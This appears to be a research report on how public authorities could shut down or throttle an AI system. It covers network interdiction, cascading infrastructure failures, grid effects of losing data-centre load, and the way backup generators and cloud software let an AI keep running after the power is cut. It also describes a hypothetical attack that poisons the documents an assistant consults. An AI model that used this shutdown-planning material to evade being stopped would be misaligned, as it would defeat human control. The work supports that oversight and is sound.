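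R. Kevin Wood set out a standard version of the network interdiction problem in *Deterministic network interdiction* (1993). *Solving the Bi-Objective Maximum-Flow Network-Interdiction Problem* (Royset and Wood, 2007) describes that version as a network in which every link has a capacity and a removal cost. The first player chooses which links to remove to make the second player's maximum flow as small as possible. With small changes, the same approach works for removing components instead of links.

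Suppose A can deliver 50 megawatts, G can deliver 10, and each hall can use 30. The best plan then changes with the budget.

| Budget | Best removal | Power that can still reach the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | Nothing | 60 megawatts |
| 2 | G | 50 megawatts |
| 3 or 4 | A | 10 megawatts |
| 5 | A and G | None |

Raising the budget from 2 to 3 reduces the AI's power by 40 megawatts, but raising it from 3 to 4 reduces it no further. Royset and Wood's method computes the whole trade-off between budget and power. They recommend it to military commanders who do not know in advance what resources they will have, and an authority preparing for an emergency is in a similar position.

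Their method assigns a penalty to removing links. Each link in a cut then counts as either the penalty for removing it or the flow it can carry, whichever is less. For any fixed penalty, this is an ordinary minimum cut problem. Varying the penalty gives part of the trade-off between removals and remaining flow, and a search through other nearly minimal cuts fills the gaps. In their tests, this was 10 to 100 times faster than using a standard optimisation program for the search.

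A partial reduction is harder to plan than a complete stop because the planner has to consider capacities as well as removal costs. Within each cut, the planner must decide which removals eliminate the most capacity for the money, and a large network can have an enormous number of cuts. Royset and Wood note that the problem remains NP-complete even if every removal costs the same.

*Discounted Cuts* (Drange, Fomin and colleagues, 2025) studies the case in which the first player may remove a fixed number of links, k. To reduce the flow as much as possible, the player must find the cut with the smallest capacity after its k largest links are excluded. If all links have the same capacity, the player can find a minimum cut and remove k of its links. But the problem is NP-complete even if every link has a capacity of 1 or 2.

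Drange and colleagues also find that the problem is easy for a large class of networks, those of bounded genus. These networks can be drawn without crossings on a surface with a limited number of handles, each of which lets some lines pass over others. A sphere has no handles and a doughnut has one. For networks in this class, their method takes polynomial time as long as the capacities are not extremely large, and for planar networks the capacities can be any size. They say that many transport and infrastructure networks belong to this class.

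However, one term in the running time quadruples with every handle, so ten handles multiply it by about a million. A drawing of a town's power lines alone might need few handles, but adding data cables and cooling pipes would probably require many more. The result also applies only to removing two-way links. For removing components, Aissi and colleagues show that finding a plan close to the best without loosening the target for the remaining flow is about as hard as a well-known unsolved approximation problem, even when all capacities and removal costs are equal.

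### Throttling instead of switching off

*Shortest‐Path Network Interdiction* (Israeli and Wood, 2002) presents an early model of weakening a network instead of removing parts of it, in which the first player can either destroy a link or make it longer. For an AI service, a longer link could represent a slower connection between its machines.

Aissi and colleagues study a version called vertex downgrading, which is closer to throttling, in which an operator limits a hall's power or the number of requests it may process. They give each link four capacities, which apply when the planner downgrades neither end, only the first, only the second, or both. A line from generator G to hall H1 might carry 10 megawatts normally, 6 if the planner throttles only the generator, 5 if only the hall, and 2 if both.

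In practice, throttling usually has several settings. Aissi and colleagues allow for this, but their guarantee weakens as the number of settings grows. The factor of four, on both the budget and the remaining flow, holds for a single reduced setting. It rises to 12 for three reduced settings, such as limiting a hall to 75%, 50% or 25% of its power.

Throttling can spare services that share a hall with the AI. If the emergency dispatch computers in H2 need 1 megawatt, the authorities could limit the hall's power to that amount. But a limit on the whole hall does not determine which machines get that power, so this works only if the authorities can trust the operator's software to give it to dispatch.

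### When the planner wants little damage

Much of this research studies how to attack a network. *Network Topology Evaluation and Dismantling* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares methods for breaking a network into small pieces with as few removals as possible, a problem that is also NP-hard. A public authority, by contrast, wants to isolate one service and leave the rest of the network intact. A component that holds much of the network together is a good target for an attacker, but it may be the worst choice for the authority because hospitals and water pumps are likely to need it too.

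A related task is the critical node problem. *Complexity of the Multilevel Critical Node Problem* (2020) describes its original form, in which the planner removes a limited number of components so that as few pairs as possible remain connected. Otto and colleagues adapt a version with "vulnerable" nodes to the defence of a factory. In their scenario, a security officer wants to isolate a few devices during a cyberattack while keeping the plant running, because restarting it could take days or weeks.

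They count a connected pair of devices as vulnerable if at least one of the two is under attack, and as healthy otherwise. Their program first minimizes the number of vulnerable pairs, then chooses, among the plans that tie, the one that leaves the most healthy pairs. This resembles shutting down an AI, with the machines that run it in place of the attacked devices.

In one test on the factory network, 29 of the 288 devices were under attack. A faster, approximate program that chose up to three devices at a time eliminated every vulnerable pair by isolating 22 devices, fewer than the 29 under attack. But the number of healthy pairs fell by 88%, from 33,411 to 3,867, because the program's rule puts any reduction in vulnerable pairs, however small, ahead of keeping any number of healthy ones.

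Removing more devices sometimes does less collateral damage. In a simulated network of 50 devices, half of them under attack, the best plan that removed nine devices left 21 healthy pairs, and the best plan that removed ten left 55. Both plans eliminated every vulnerable pair.

Counting pairs is still a crude measure of harm, since losing a hospital's connection counts the same as losing any other. Otto and colleagues suggest giving devices different weights and avoiding those critical to production, but leave both for future work. For an AI shutdown, the authority could use the damage figures from the previous section as weights, so it would not have to put stopping the AI ahead of everything else.

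In an interdiction game, all rerouting works against the side that makes the cut, but in a shutdown, some rerouting helps the public authority. A utility that moves the clinic to another line makes the authority's task easier, while an AI company that brings in a new generator makes it harder. During a planned decommissioning, the AI company may cooperate too, in which case the authority has no opponent.

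The authority can also prepare in ways an attacker usually cannot. It can require owners to disclose their connections, then run a slow but exact program for days before any emergency. It would need to recalculate the resulting plan whenever someone connected a new clinic or moved a dispatch computer.

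## How far does the damage spread when one infrastructure component is removed?

Removing one component can stop others that depend on it, so adding up a fixed damage figure for each removed component can give the wrong total. Suppose substation P powers telephone exchange X, which carries the signals that control a set of water pumps. Losing the telephones does 15 units of damage, losing the pumps does 20, and cutting off P's other customers does 10, so removing P does 45. Planners who ignore the telephones and pumps would estimate only 10. Planners who add the damage from removing P alone (45) to the damage from removing X alone (35) would estimate 80 for removing both, but the true figure is still 45.

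In a one-way chain like this, planners can follow the arrows from each removed component and count every loss once. Interdependence makes this harder. If the exchange also controls a second substation, and that substation powers other exchanges, the failure may pass back and forth between the two networks. Planners then have to work out the whole cascade for every cut they consider. The minimum-cut calculation cannot do this because it gives each component one fixed weight.

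### Four kinds of interdependence

Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly (2001) described four classes of interdependence, which can overlap. Petit and Lewis (2015), in *Critical Infrastructure Logical Dependencies*, also apply these classes to one-way dependencies, which is useful here because a service can rely on AI without the AI relying on it.

| Class | What links the two systems | Example from the 2001 paper | Example with AI |
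|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Each needs a material output of the other | A railway and a coal-fired power station | A plant supplies a server hall with electricity, and the hall's waste heat feeds the plant's heating network |
| Cyber | One needs information that the other transmits | Computers that manage the flow of railcars | Ostley's water utility needs the AI's pump schedule |
| Geographic | They are so close that one local event can affect both | A power line and a fibre-optic cable under the same bridge | Ostley's AI and its dispatch computers are in one building |
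| Logical | Anything else, such as human decisions | Cheap petrol brings more holiday traffic | After a medical chatbot closes, its users phone for ambulances |

A diagram of who supplies whom will show the physical and cyber links. It can miss geographic links, because systems that share a location may not supply each other, so somebody has to compare the diagram with a map. An order to close the building would affect Ostley's dispatch computers the same way a fire would. Logical links are probably the hardest to record in advance, since they depend on what people do after the shutdown. An inspector can find the dispatch computers by walking through the building, but can only guess how many chatbot users would phone for an ambulance.

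### Two networks that need each other

Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2010), modelled an extreme case in which failures pass back and forth between two networks of equal size, such as power stations and the computers that control them. Each station depends on exactly one computer, which depends on that station in turn. A component works only if its partner works and it belongs to the largest connected group in its own network.

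A small example shows how the rounds of failure alternate. Power lines connect six stations in the order 1-2-3-4-5-6, and data links connect their six computers in the order 6-1-5-4-2-3.

1. Somebody removes station 2. Station 1 has lost its only line, so it stops too. Stations 3 to 6 are still connected.
2. Computers 1 and 2 stop because their stations have stopped. This leaves computers 3 and 6 without any links, so they stop as well. Computers 4 and 5 are still connected.
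3. Stations 3 and 6 stop because their computers have stopped. Stations 4 and 5 are still connected, and the cascade ends.

Removing one station has stopped four of the six. If the stations had not needed computers, only stations 1 and 2 would have stopped.

In large networks with randomly placed links, the outcome depends on how many components are removed and on k, the average number of links per component. Buldyrev and colleagues calculated that part of a pair of interdependent networks survives only if the share of components left after the initial removal is at least 2.4554/k. Hu and colleagues give the threshold for a single random network as 1/k. If k is 4, a single network collapses when 75% of its components are removed, but the interdependent pair collapses at about 38.6%.

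The collapse of the pair is also sudden. At the threshold, 1.2564/k of the components still work, which is 31% when k is 4. Just beyond it, none do. Solving the equations for very large networks with an average of four links gives these results:

| Removed at random | Still working in a single network | Still working in each interdependent network |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
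| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 40% | 53% | None |

An official who watched the first three steps would have little warning of the fourth.

The 2009 preprint by Buldyrev and colleagues gives equations for each round of the cascade. When 40% of the components are removed, the share still working is 52.7% after one round, then 43.4%, 39.1%, 36.4% and 34.3%. The losses shrink until the eighth round, when only about 1.4% of the original components stop working. They then grow again, and after the fifteenth round no components still work. In *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review that Buldyrev co-wrote, Valdez, Shekhtman and colleagues suggest using this slow period to stop a cascade with few resources. The slowdown could also mislead operators into thinking the worst was over.

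Interdependence also changes which networks are robust. A single network with a few very well-connected components, or hubs, survives random failures well because most failures miss the hubs. Buldyrev and colleagues found that hubs become a weakness when two networks depend on each other, because a hub in one may depend on a poorly connected component in the other. For example, a data centre that serves hundreds of organisations might depend on one small substation.

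### Partial and long-distance dependencies

Few real systems depend on each other so completely. Every server hall needs electricity, but a substation may be able to run without AI. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin (2010), in *Interdependent networks*, therefore let only some components in each network depend on the other. The collapse is still sudden if many do, but if few do, the working part shrinks gradually to nothing as more components are removed. Even then, failures pass back and forth between the networks in rounds.

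Parshani and colleagues calculated that, when two networks are equally well connected and every component of the first depends on the second, collapse becomes sudden once more than about 21% of the second network's components depend on the first. If the model applied to server halls and the grid, sudden collapse would become possible only once about a fifth of the grid's components could not run without AI.

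However, this result depends on the links being random. *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks* (2012) studies lattices, in which each component connects only to its nearest neighbours, like the crossings in a street grid. Any amount of coupling between two lattices makes the collapse sudden. A single lattice falls apart when about 41% of its components are gone, while two fully coupled lattices fall apart when about 17% are gone.

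In the 2012 model, a component can depend on a partner anywhere on the map. Valdez and colleagues report that the collapse of two fully coupled lattices is gradual again when partners must be close together. It becomes sudden when dependencies can be longer than about eight times the distance between neighbours.

All these results concern random removals across the whole network, whereas a shutdown would remove a few components, often in one place. Valdez and colleagues also describe localized damage. In some networks with long dependencies, a hole that reaches a certain size spreads until the entire network has failed, while smaller holes do not spread. This threshold is the same however large the network is.

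A clinic usually gets its electricity from a nearby substation, but a water utility may get its AI service from a data centre hundreds of kilometres away. AI may therefore add the long-distance dependencies that are most dangerous in these models. This is only a reason to look for such dependencies, because the models leave out most of what makes real infrastructure work.

### Objections from power engineering

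Buldyrev and colleagues illustrated their model with the blackout that affected much of Italy on 28 September 2003. In their account, power station shutdowns stopped internet nodes, which caused more power stations to fail. Korkali, Veneman and colleagues dispute this reading in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence* (2017). They note that grid operators use their own control networks instead of the public internet, and that most nodes in these networks have batteries. According to the reports they cite, communication failures slowed the restoration of power in Italy, which lengthened the blackout rather than spreading it to new areas.

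Valdez and colleagues accept that the 2010 model cannot represent a real power grid and its control system directly. In the model, any group of components that separates from the largest group fails, but in a real grid, a separated group can keep running if it has enough generation of its own. Splitting a grid into such islands can even stop a cascade.

When a power line fails, its current moves to all the parallel routes at once, in proportions set by physical laws, and may overload a line far away. Korkali and colleagues point out that many successive failures in the 1996 blackout in the western United States were hundreds of miles apart. A planner who checked only the neighbours of a removed substation could miss the next failure.

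Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, tested how well a map of a power grid's connections predicts blackouts. In a simulation of power flows, they removed up to ten components from each of 40 areas of the eastern North American grid, then compared the size of the resulting blackouts with measures based on the map. One of these measures, connectivity loss, is the average share of generators that a point in the network can no longer reach.

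The correlation between connectivity loss and blackout size was 0.477 across all the tests, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. For random removals, it was only 0.21. Many removals that reduced connectivity by less than 10% still caused very large blackouts.

The drawing was a better guide to averages. By both measures, connectivity loss and the simulation, removing well-connected or busy components usually does more harm than removing random ones. In the simulation, removing the ten components that carried the most power cut off 72% of demand on average, compared with 20% for ten random components and 5% for the ten that carried the least power. But officials planning a shutdown need a power-flow simulation to predict what will happen if they remove one particular substation.

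### When coupling makes a grid safer

Korkali and colleagues also found that connecting a power grid to a communications network can reduce the risk of a large blackout. They removed random nodes from a 2,383-node model of the Polish grid and measured how often the grid could still meet at least half of its original demand. A control centre used the communications network to detect overloaded lines and reduce supply or demand before more lines failed.

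The effect of adding connections between the networks depended on how failures could spread from one to the other. If batteries kept communications running through any grid failure, more connections always made the grid more robust. More connections still helped when the batteries were imperfect and a communications node had a 50% chance of failing if its area lost half its power. But if a communications failure also immediately shut down the generators and customers at the same point, more connections made the grid more fragile. Korkali and colleagues note that this design differs substantially from industry standards.

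Coupling two networks can also limit damage by letting each absorb some of the other's load. In *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011), adding connections between two networks based on real power grids reduced one network's chance of a large cascade by 70%. Adding connections beyond a certain point increased the risk again.

The exact thresholds from the 2010 model are therefore a poor guide to real infrastructure, but its central warning about coupling still holds. Korkali and colleagues simulated real power flows and found that coupling still did harm when failures crossed automatically in both directions. To estimate the damage from shutting down an AI system, planners need to know both how many connections a service has to it and whether the service would stop immediately or continue on its fallback.

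### Choosing what to remove

Someone who wants to destroy two interdependent networks can remove a few components and let the resulting cascade of failures destroy the rest. *Deep-learning-aided dismantling of interdependent networks* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) includes these cascades, which Hu and colleagues leave out of their comparison of dismantling methods. Its program, MultiDismantler, searches for the sequence of removals that breaks up two networks with the least effort. The networks have one-to-one dependencies, as in the 2010 model.

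The program learns by trial and error on more than 20,000 invented networks of 30 to 50 components. It removes one component at a time and scores higher the more it shrinks the largest group of components still connected in both networks. Gu and colleagues then use it on much larger networks. They count the networks as dismantled when the largest group is smaller than the square root of its original size, so a group of 10,000 must shrink to fewer than 100.

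The researchers tested MultiDismantler with three ways of weighting removals: giving every component the same weight, weighting each component by the number of links lost with it, and assigning weights at random to represent uncertainty. Across nine real networks with equal weights, MultiDismantler needed to remove about 7% fewer components than the next best method to reach the target. On networks small enough for a computer to try every sequence of removals, it found the best sequence. The methods it beat were designed for single networks, so the comparison mainly shows the value of taking the second network into account.

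The nine networks include air routes, social networks and biological networks, but none pairs a power grid with a communications network, so the results are weak evidence of how the program would perform on infrastructure. The program also doesn't model power flows, and every dependency in it passes on failures automatically.

MultiDismantler's ranking can help protect a network as well as break it up. Gu and colleagues repeatedly protected the 1% of components that a method ranked highest and then removed another 1%. When the removals targeted important components, protecting MultiDismantler's choices worked at least as well as protecting any other method's choices on eight of the nine networks. But those removals followed MultiDismantler's own ranking, which may have given it an advantage.

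*Decision-Making Frameworks for Network Resilience* (Svindland and Voß, 2023) sets up the problem in a way that better suits a public authority. A supervisor decides which networks are acceptable, which changes are allowed, and whether to measure those changes by their monetary cost or by the network function lost. For a shutdown, an acceptable network could be one in which the AI has stopped and the hospital still has power. Besides removals, the allowed changes can include adding a backup or splitting one component into two.

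Removing components can limit a cascade. Valdez and colleagues describe simulations in which the failure of one component overloads others. Deliberately switching off some lightly loaded components just after the first failure left more of the network working at the end, although switching off too many did harm. Authorities can therefore sometimes reduce the total damage by shutting down an additional component, which would be impossible if the total were the sum of the damage from removing each component separately.

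### AI can spread failures or help stop them

An AI system can also affect a cascade through the decisions it makes or recommends. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of the security risks of frontier AI in critical infrastructure, argues that AI can create routes for failure that maps of physical connections do not show. Two utilities with no cable between them may make the same mistake at the same time because they use the same model or data.

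The review gives the hypothetical example of an electricity company whose AI assistant helps staff respond to incidents. An attacker tampers with documents that the assistant consults, and the assistant recommends an unsafe switching action. A tired, rushed operator accepts the advice because it looks like normal procedure. The switching action puts neighbouring systems under stress, while other automated tools reuse the same false information and delay the recovery. The review is a qualitative synthesis and does not estimate how often such cascades would happen.

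Thapa and colleagues also see defensive uses for AI, such as detecting attacks at machine speed and supporting human operators. To limit the damage from errors, they recommend mapping dependencies, restricting what an AI system can do and connect to, requiring human approval for some actions, and keeping a way to reverse them. These measures would also make a later shutdown easier, because fewer services would stop without warning.

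If an AI system helps to stop cascades, however, shutting it down removes that protection. Suppose an AI does the work of the control centre in Korkali and colleagues' simulation. Every home may still have electricity on the day the AI is withdrawn, so a list of interrupted services would show no damage. But the next time several lines fail, the operator may be unable to reduce the load quickly enough to prevent a blackout. The damage from the shutdown therefore includes a higher risk of blackouts until the operator has a replacement.

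This risk is greater if neighbouring utilities use the same model, because an emergency shutdown would remove the protection from all of them at once. In a planned decommissioning, the authorities could withdraw the model from one utility at a time and test each replacement while the neighbours can still help.

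## What happens to the grid and to other users when an AI data centre is switched off?

An electricity grid stores very little energy, so its generators have to produce almost exactly as much power as customers use at every moment. If a large data centre stops drawing power within a second, the generators produce too much power until their controls reduce their output.

When a data centre switches off, the surplus power makes the grid's generators spin faster. Most of them turn in step with the grid's alternating current, which completes 60 cycles a second (60 hertz) in North America, so the current's frequency rises too. It initially rises at a rate of f × P / 2E, where f is the normal frequency, P is the surplus power and E is the energy stored in all the spinning machines. Suppose the machines on a 60-hertz grid store 200,000 megawatt-seconds. Losing 1,000 megawatts of load then raises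 the frequency by 0.15 hertz per second, compared with 0.015 on a grid with ten times as much stored energy. Over the next few seconds, automatic controls reduce the power driving the generators. If the frequency rises too far before that, protective equipment disconnects some generators, which may turn the surplus into a shortage.

Voltage rises as well. A power line loses more voltage along its length when it carries more current, so utilities use capacitor banks to raise the voltage near heavy users. When a heavy user disconnects, the line loses less voltage but the capacitor banks keep raising it, so the neighbours' voltage goes above normal.

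A sudden loss of load raises the frequency much more on a small grid than on a large one. In December 2022, faults near Odessa, Texas, caused load to drop by about 1,600 megawatts. *ERCOT Perspective on Large Load Modeling Needs* (Conto, 2025) reports that the frequency reached 60.235 hertz and took twelve and a half minutes to return to normal. ERCOT runs most of the Texas grid, which is much smaller than the one that covers the eastern United States. When the eastern grid lost a similar amount of load in 2024, its frequency rose only a fifth as far. Data centres accounted for all of the load lost in 2024, whereas large electronic loads made up only about 162 of the 1,600 megawatts lost in Texas, and oil and gas sites accounted for more.

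### The Virginia events

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the continent's grids, investigated what followed and published the sequence of events in January 2025 in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*.

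Protective equipment cut off the faulty line, then automatically tried to reconnect it in case the fault had cleared. The fault was permanent, so each attempt caused another dip in voltage. Six dips occurred in 82 seconds, each lasting 42 to 66 milliseconds and lowering the local voltage to between 25% and 40% of normal.

The data centres' own equipment switched them to backup power, and the utility's equipment disconnected none of them. Some data centres count voltage dips, typically switch to backup after three in a minute, and stay there until somebody reconnects them by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. Of the roughly 1,500 megawatts of demand lost in total, about 1,260 left the grid at that moment and did not return for hours.

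Frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz and settled after about four minutes. Voltage rose to 7% above normal, and operators switched off capacitor banks to bring it down. NERC judged that neither had reached a worrying level, but warned that grid planners had historically prepared for losing large generators, not this much load.

A larger event followed two years later in the same area. PJM, which runs the grid for all or part of 13 states and Washington, DC, reports that a mechanical failure took a 230-kilovolt line out of service at 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026. Data centres drawing 2,970 megawatts moved to backup power. This raised the voltage on the grid, which caused data centres drawing another 1,099 megawatts to leave as well. PJM's total demand fell from 99,984 to 96,205 megawatts, a net drop of about 3,800.

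PJM reduced generation and brought supply and demand back within its limits in nine minutes, within the 30-minute standard. It reported no significant effect on reliability. *Large Load Risk* (Henry, 2026) notes that the frequency spike was visible across the whole eastern grid and that conditions took longer than usual to return to normal. 404 Media reported that lights flickered in homes from Washington to Chicago, though it attributed the event to a data centre and did not mention the line failure.

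Large losses of data-centre load are becoming common. According to the American Public Power Association, NERC counted two above 1,000 megawatts in 2025 and many more above 100. The exact sizes are uncertain. PJM puts a loss in February 2025 at about 1,500 megawatts, while Utility Dive reports a NERC figure of 1,800 for that month.

None of these events was an AI shutdown, but a shutdown would affect the grid in much the same way if it removed the same load just as quickly. The July 2026 event shows that a large grid can absorb a sudden loss of nearly 4,000 megawatts on a summer morning. It might cope less well on a mild night. Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* points out that generators already running at their minimum cannot reduce their output further.

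### How much load can a grid lose at once?

NERC sets a benchmark for how much sudden loss of generation each grid should withstand, and ERCOT has calculated a limit for the sudden loss of load.

| Grid | What the figure measures | Megawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern | Largest single loss of generation (2018) | 1,732 |
| Eastern | Two largest losses of generation together (2018) | 3,209 |
| Eastern | Load lost in July 2024 | about 1,500 |
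| Eastern | Load lost in July 2026 | about 3,800 |
| Texas | Largest sudden loss of load before frequency may become unstable | 3,200 |

The generation figures come from NERC's *Proposed Resource Loss Protection Criteria* (2018). They give only a sense of scale, because losing a generator lowers the grid's frequency while losing a customer raises it. Still, the July 2026 event was larger than the two biggest generation losses combined.

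The Texas limit on loss of load applies directly to switching off an AI data centre. *PGRR 122 Reliability Performance Criteria for Loss of Load* (Huang, 2026) reports that ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, found that new transmission lines would help little in most of the cases it tested, and that paying for very fast cuts in generation would not be effective either. ERCOT also limits the load that one failure may disconnect at newer sites to 1,000 megawatts, but older sites are exempt.

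In its assessment of 2025, Texas RE, which monitors grid reliability in the state, still described sudden losses of data-centre demand as "faint signals". In June 2026, ERCOT's *Results of Final Ad Hoc Interim VRT Assessment for Large Loads* (2026) identified four groups of large customers that could each exceed the 3,200-megawatt limit if they ran at their full approved capacity and dropped out together. All four were drawing less than that at the time.

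A large grid can therefore probably handle the shutdown of one AI data centre, but it may not be able to handle an order that covers a whole cluster. Suppose the authorities in Texas want to stop an AI that runs at ten sites, each drawing 400 megawatts. Stopping all ten in the same second would remove 4,000 megawatts, which is 800 over the limit. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) says that a sudden loss leaves "little or no room for real-time responses". If the sites instead reduce their load by a combined 100 megawatts a minute, the shutdown takes 40 minutes, and the grid operator can lower generation and switch off capacitor banks at the same pace.

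A data centre's power demand collapses however the AI is stopped. If the developer ends every task with one command, the machines go idle and draw far less power, even though the power supply is still on.

Forty minutes may be too long to leave a dangerous system running. The authorities could cut its network connections first, then reduce the power in steps. This would help most with an AI whose work is done inside the building, because machines that serve outside users would stop receiving requests and some of their load would drop immediately.

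Grid operators are starting to collect the information that a staged shutdown would need. NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), an alert issued in May, lists seven actions for utilities and grid operators, including asking data centres how quickly their demand can rise and fall, studying what happens if many disconnect at the same time, and setting up direct communication with them for emergencies. An earlier alert found that most of these organisations lacked adequate procedures. They have to report what they have done, but face no penalty for ignoring the advice.

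In July 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates interstate electricity, ordered NERC to submit the first enforceable standards for data centres by the end of the year. PJM does not expect requirements to stay connected through brief voltage dips until 2027, but Texas has had such a rule since August 2026. These requirements should prevent accidental disconnections like the ones in Virginia, but a deliberate shutdown would still need its own schedule.

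Operators also need to plan how a suspension will end. NERC warns that large loads can upset the balance between supply and demand when they return, and recommends that operators agree in advance how quickly a data centre may reconnect.

### Why cutting the power may not stop the AI

In both July events, the data centres disconnected from the grid to keep their machines running. A typical data centre has an uninterruptible power supply, which switches the machines to batteries as soon as the voltage dips. If the grid does not recover, generators take over, and the batteries last only long enough for them to start. Some sites instead use a heavy flywheel, which keeps producing electricity while a diesel engine starts. *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, whose author designs data-centre power systems at Amazon Web Services, describes a facility that switches to backup power and "keeps computing without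 dropping a transaction".

Colgan and colleagues support their warning about backup power with two recent events in which it kept data centres running. The Virginia events of July 2024 and July 2026 fit that description, and the one in February 2025 may too. In both July events, the data centres' own equipment switched them to backup power. A utility that opened a breaker would trigger the same equipment, which could not distinguish a power cut ordered by officials from a disturbance caused by a storm.

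Cutting the power from outside could therefore do the most harm to people who were not the target. If Ostley's utility switches off the substation that the AI shares with the hospital, the AI moves to its generators. The hospital does the same if it has generators, but nearby homes and small clinics on the same supply lose power immediately. The AI keeps running until its fuel runs out, which a delivery could delay.

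To stop the computing, someone also has to keep the site's generators from running or shut down the machines directly. The operator can do either, and if it is willing to, the authorities hardly need the utility. If it refuses, cutting the grid supply achieves little until the authorities have people inside the building or control over its fuel.

### Rules for cutting off large customers in an emergency

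Grid authorities can already tell some data centres to stop using grid power, and they are seeking wider powers to do so. Under Texas's Senate Bill 6, a 2025 law, utilities must be able to cut power to new customers that draw 75 megawatts or more when a power shortage is severe enough that ordinary customers face outages. The law also lets the grid operator tell large customers with backup generators to run them or reduce their demand.

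PJM sought a similar power for a heatwave in May 2026, when it expected demand of about 135,000 megawatts while generators that could supply 40,400 were out of service. To avoid cutting off homes, Bryson (2026), in *Request for Emergency Order Under Federal Power Act, Section 202(c)*, asked the US energy secretary to let utilities disconnect data centres, which would then "automatically transfer" to backup generation. In July, the Energy Department told data centres on the East Coast to use their generators so that residents could run air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*).

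PJM's *Interim Resource Adequacy Service Proposal* (2026), filed with the federal regulator in August, would make this kind of arrangement routine for new customers of 50 megawatts or more that do not bring enough new generation to cover their own needs. When supplies ran low, these customers would have to reduce their use of the grid before others did, which they could do by switching to generators. According to the American Public Power Association, PJM would divide the cuts between areas in proportion to the new load that each had failed to match with new supply.

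All these measures succeed once a data centre stops taking power from the grid. Its machines can keep computing, so a site that runs its AI on diesel throughout the emergency has fully complied. The measures may make an AI harder to stop later, because they give data centres another reason to install generators and keep them ready.

They do solve part of the problem, though, because a utility that can disconnect a data centre on its own does not have to switch off the neighbours with it. PJM's proposal also includes a register of large customers that would record each site's location, size, backup generation and fuel. Officials planning to stop an AI would need the same information to know how much backup generation they would still have to deal with after cutting the grid supply.

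Existing procedures also give large customers some warning. On the evening of 2 July 2026, according to ReliabilityFirst, another regional reliability body, PJM told large customers in three areas that they might have to be ready to switch to backup within 15 minutes, though it never asked them to switch. A planned shutdown could use the same channels, but the instruction would have to go through the right organisation. Exelon (2026), which owns several utilities in the region, notes that PJM cannot order individual retail customers to cut their demand. The utilities and retail power suppliers choose which customers to cut. Whether anyone may use these powers against an AI when the grid is not in danger is a separate legal question.

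### When essential services share a data centre with AI

Many data centres serve several customers, as Ostley's server hall does, and closing the building cuts off all of them. In its May alert, NERC asks utilities to find out how much of each site serves AI training, AI use, ordinary computing and storage, or cryptocurrency. An official could learn from the answers whether a building has mixed uses, but not whether its ordinary computing belongs to a shop or to an ambulance service.

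Customers can also share a cloud region and the software that manages it. A region is a group of data centres that one company runs as a unit. Many unrelated services failed together for this reason in an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, which began in its Northern Virginia region late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time. Amazon traced the outage to the automated system that maintains the internet address of DynamoDB, a database that many customers and many of Amazon's own services use. Two copies of a program interfered with each other and left the address blank, so other software could not find the database.

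The services lost included the messaging apps Signal and Snapchat, the payment app Venmo, Lloyds Bank and the tax authority's website in Britain, and the AI search engine Perplexity. An official with a map of the buildings would have had little reason to link a British bank to an American search engine. These services all relied on the same supplier, and some may have used the faulty region only through another company's software.

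No data centre had lost power, and machines that customers had already started generally kept running, but customers had trouble reaching the database and starting new machines. Amazon restored the database in about three hours. The system for starting machines took about 14 hours to recover fully, because it relied on the database and had built up a backlog.

Disabling the software that manages a cloud region might cause banks and messaging services to fail while an AI that was already running carries on, as other customers' programs did in October 2025. The same software is also the best way to stop the AI without interrupting other customers, so authorities who trust it should keep it working until the AI is off.

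Closing a whole region would be worse than the 2025 outage, because the machines that kept running then would stop too. Customers who had prepared copies in another region could switch to them. The rest would try to start new machines elsewhere at the same time, and other regions might not have enough. A planned decommissioning could avoid this by moving customers out over several months. In an emergency, the authorities would depend on the cloud company's records to find the AI's machines among everyone else's.

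## How much do power, communications and other essential services rely on AI today?

Essential services use AI widely, but most of the deployments that operators have described in detail save time or money. Removing them would make a service slower or more expensive to run, but probably wouldn't stop it on the first day. New York's regulators, who opened an inquiry in September into AI at gas, water and electric utilities, said that the actual extent of its use "remains unclear" (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*).

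### Four degrees of reliance

How much an organisation relies on AI depends on what the AI does and who could do the job instead, so counting the organisations that use AI doesn't measure reliance.

| How the service uses AI | Example | What it loses on the day the AI is removed |
|---|---|---|
| AI advises staff, who make their own decision | An assistant that summarises alarms in a control room | Speed and some information |
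| Staff routinely follow the AI's output | The pump schedule at Ostley's water utility | The decision, until somebody makes it another way |
| AI acts, but a person can intervene | Software that sends ambulances unless a dispatcher objects | The action, unless enough staff are on duty to take over |
| AI controls equipment in a closed loop, measuring and adjusting without waiting for anyone | A controller that keeps voltage steady | Control of the equipment, perhaps within seconds, unless a simpler controller takes over |

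A tool can move down this table without any change to its software, for example when busy staff stop checking an assistant's advice and begin to follow it routinely. How hard a tool is to remove depends as much on the fallback as on the degree of control. A closed-loop controller with an automatic backup may be easier to remove than an advisory tool that has replaced the only people who knew how to do the job.

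The kind of model matters too. Narrow machine learning does one job, such as predicting tomorrow's electricity demand, and a utility may run it on its own computers. Thapa and colleagues distinguish it from frontier AI, which can adapt to its context, draw on many kinds of information and use other software. A single frontier model can serve thousands of organisations, so an order to withdraw it could affect a water utility and a bank on the same day without affecting an older model that forecasts demand.

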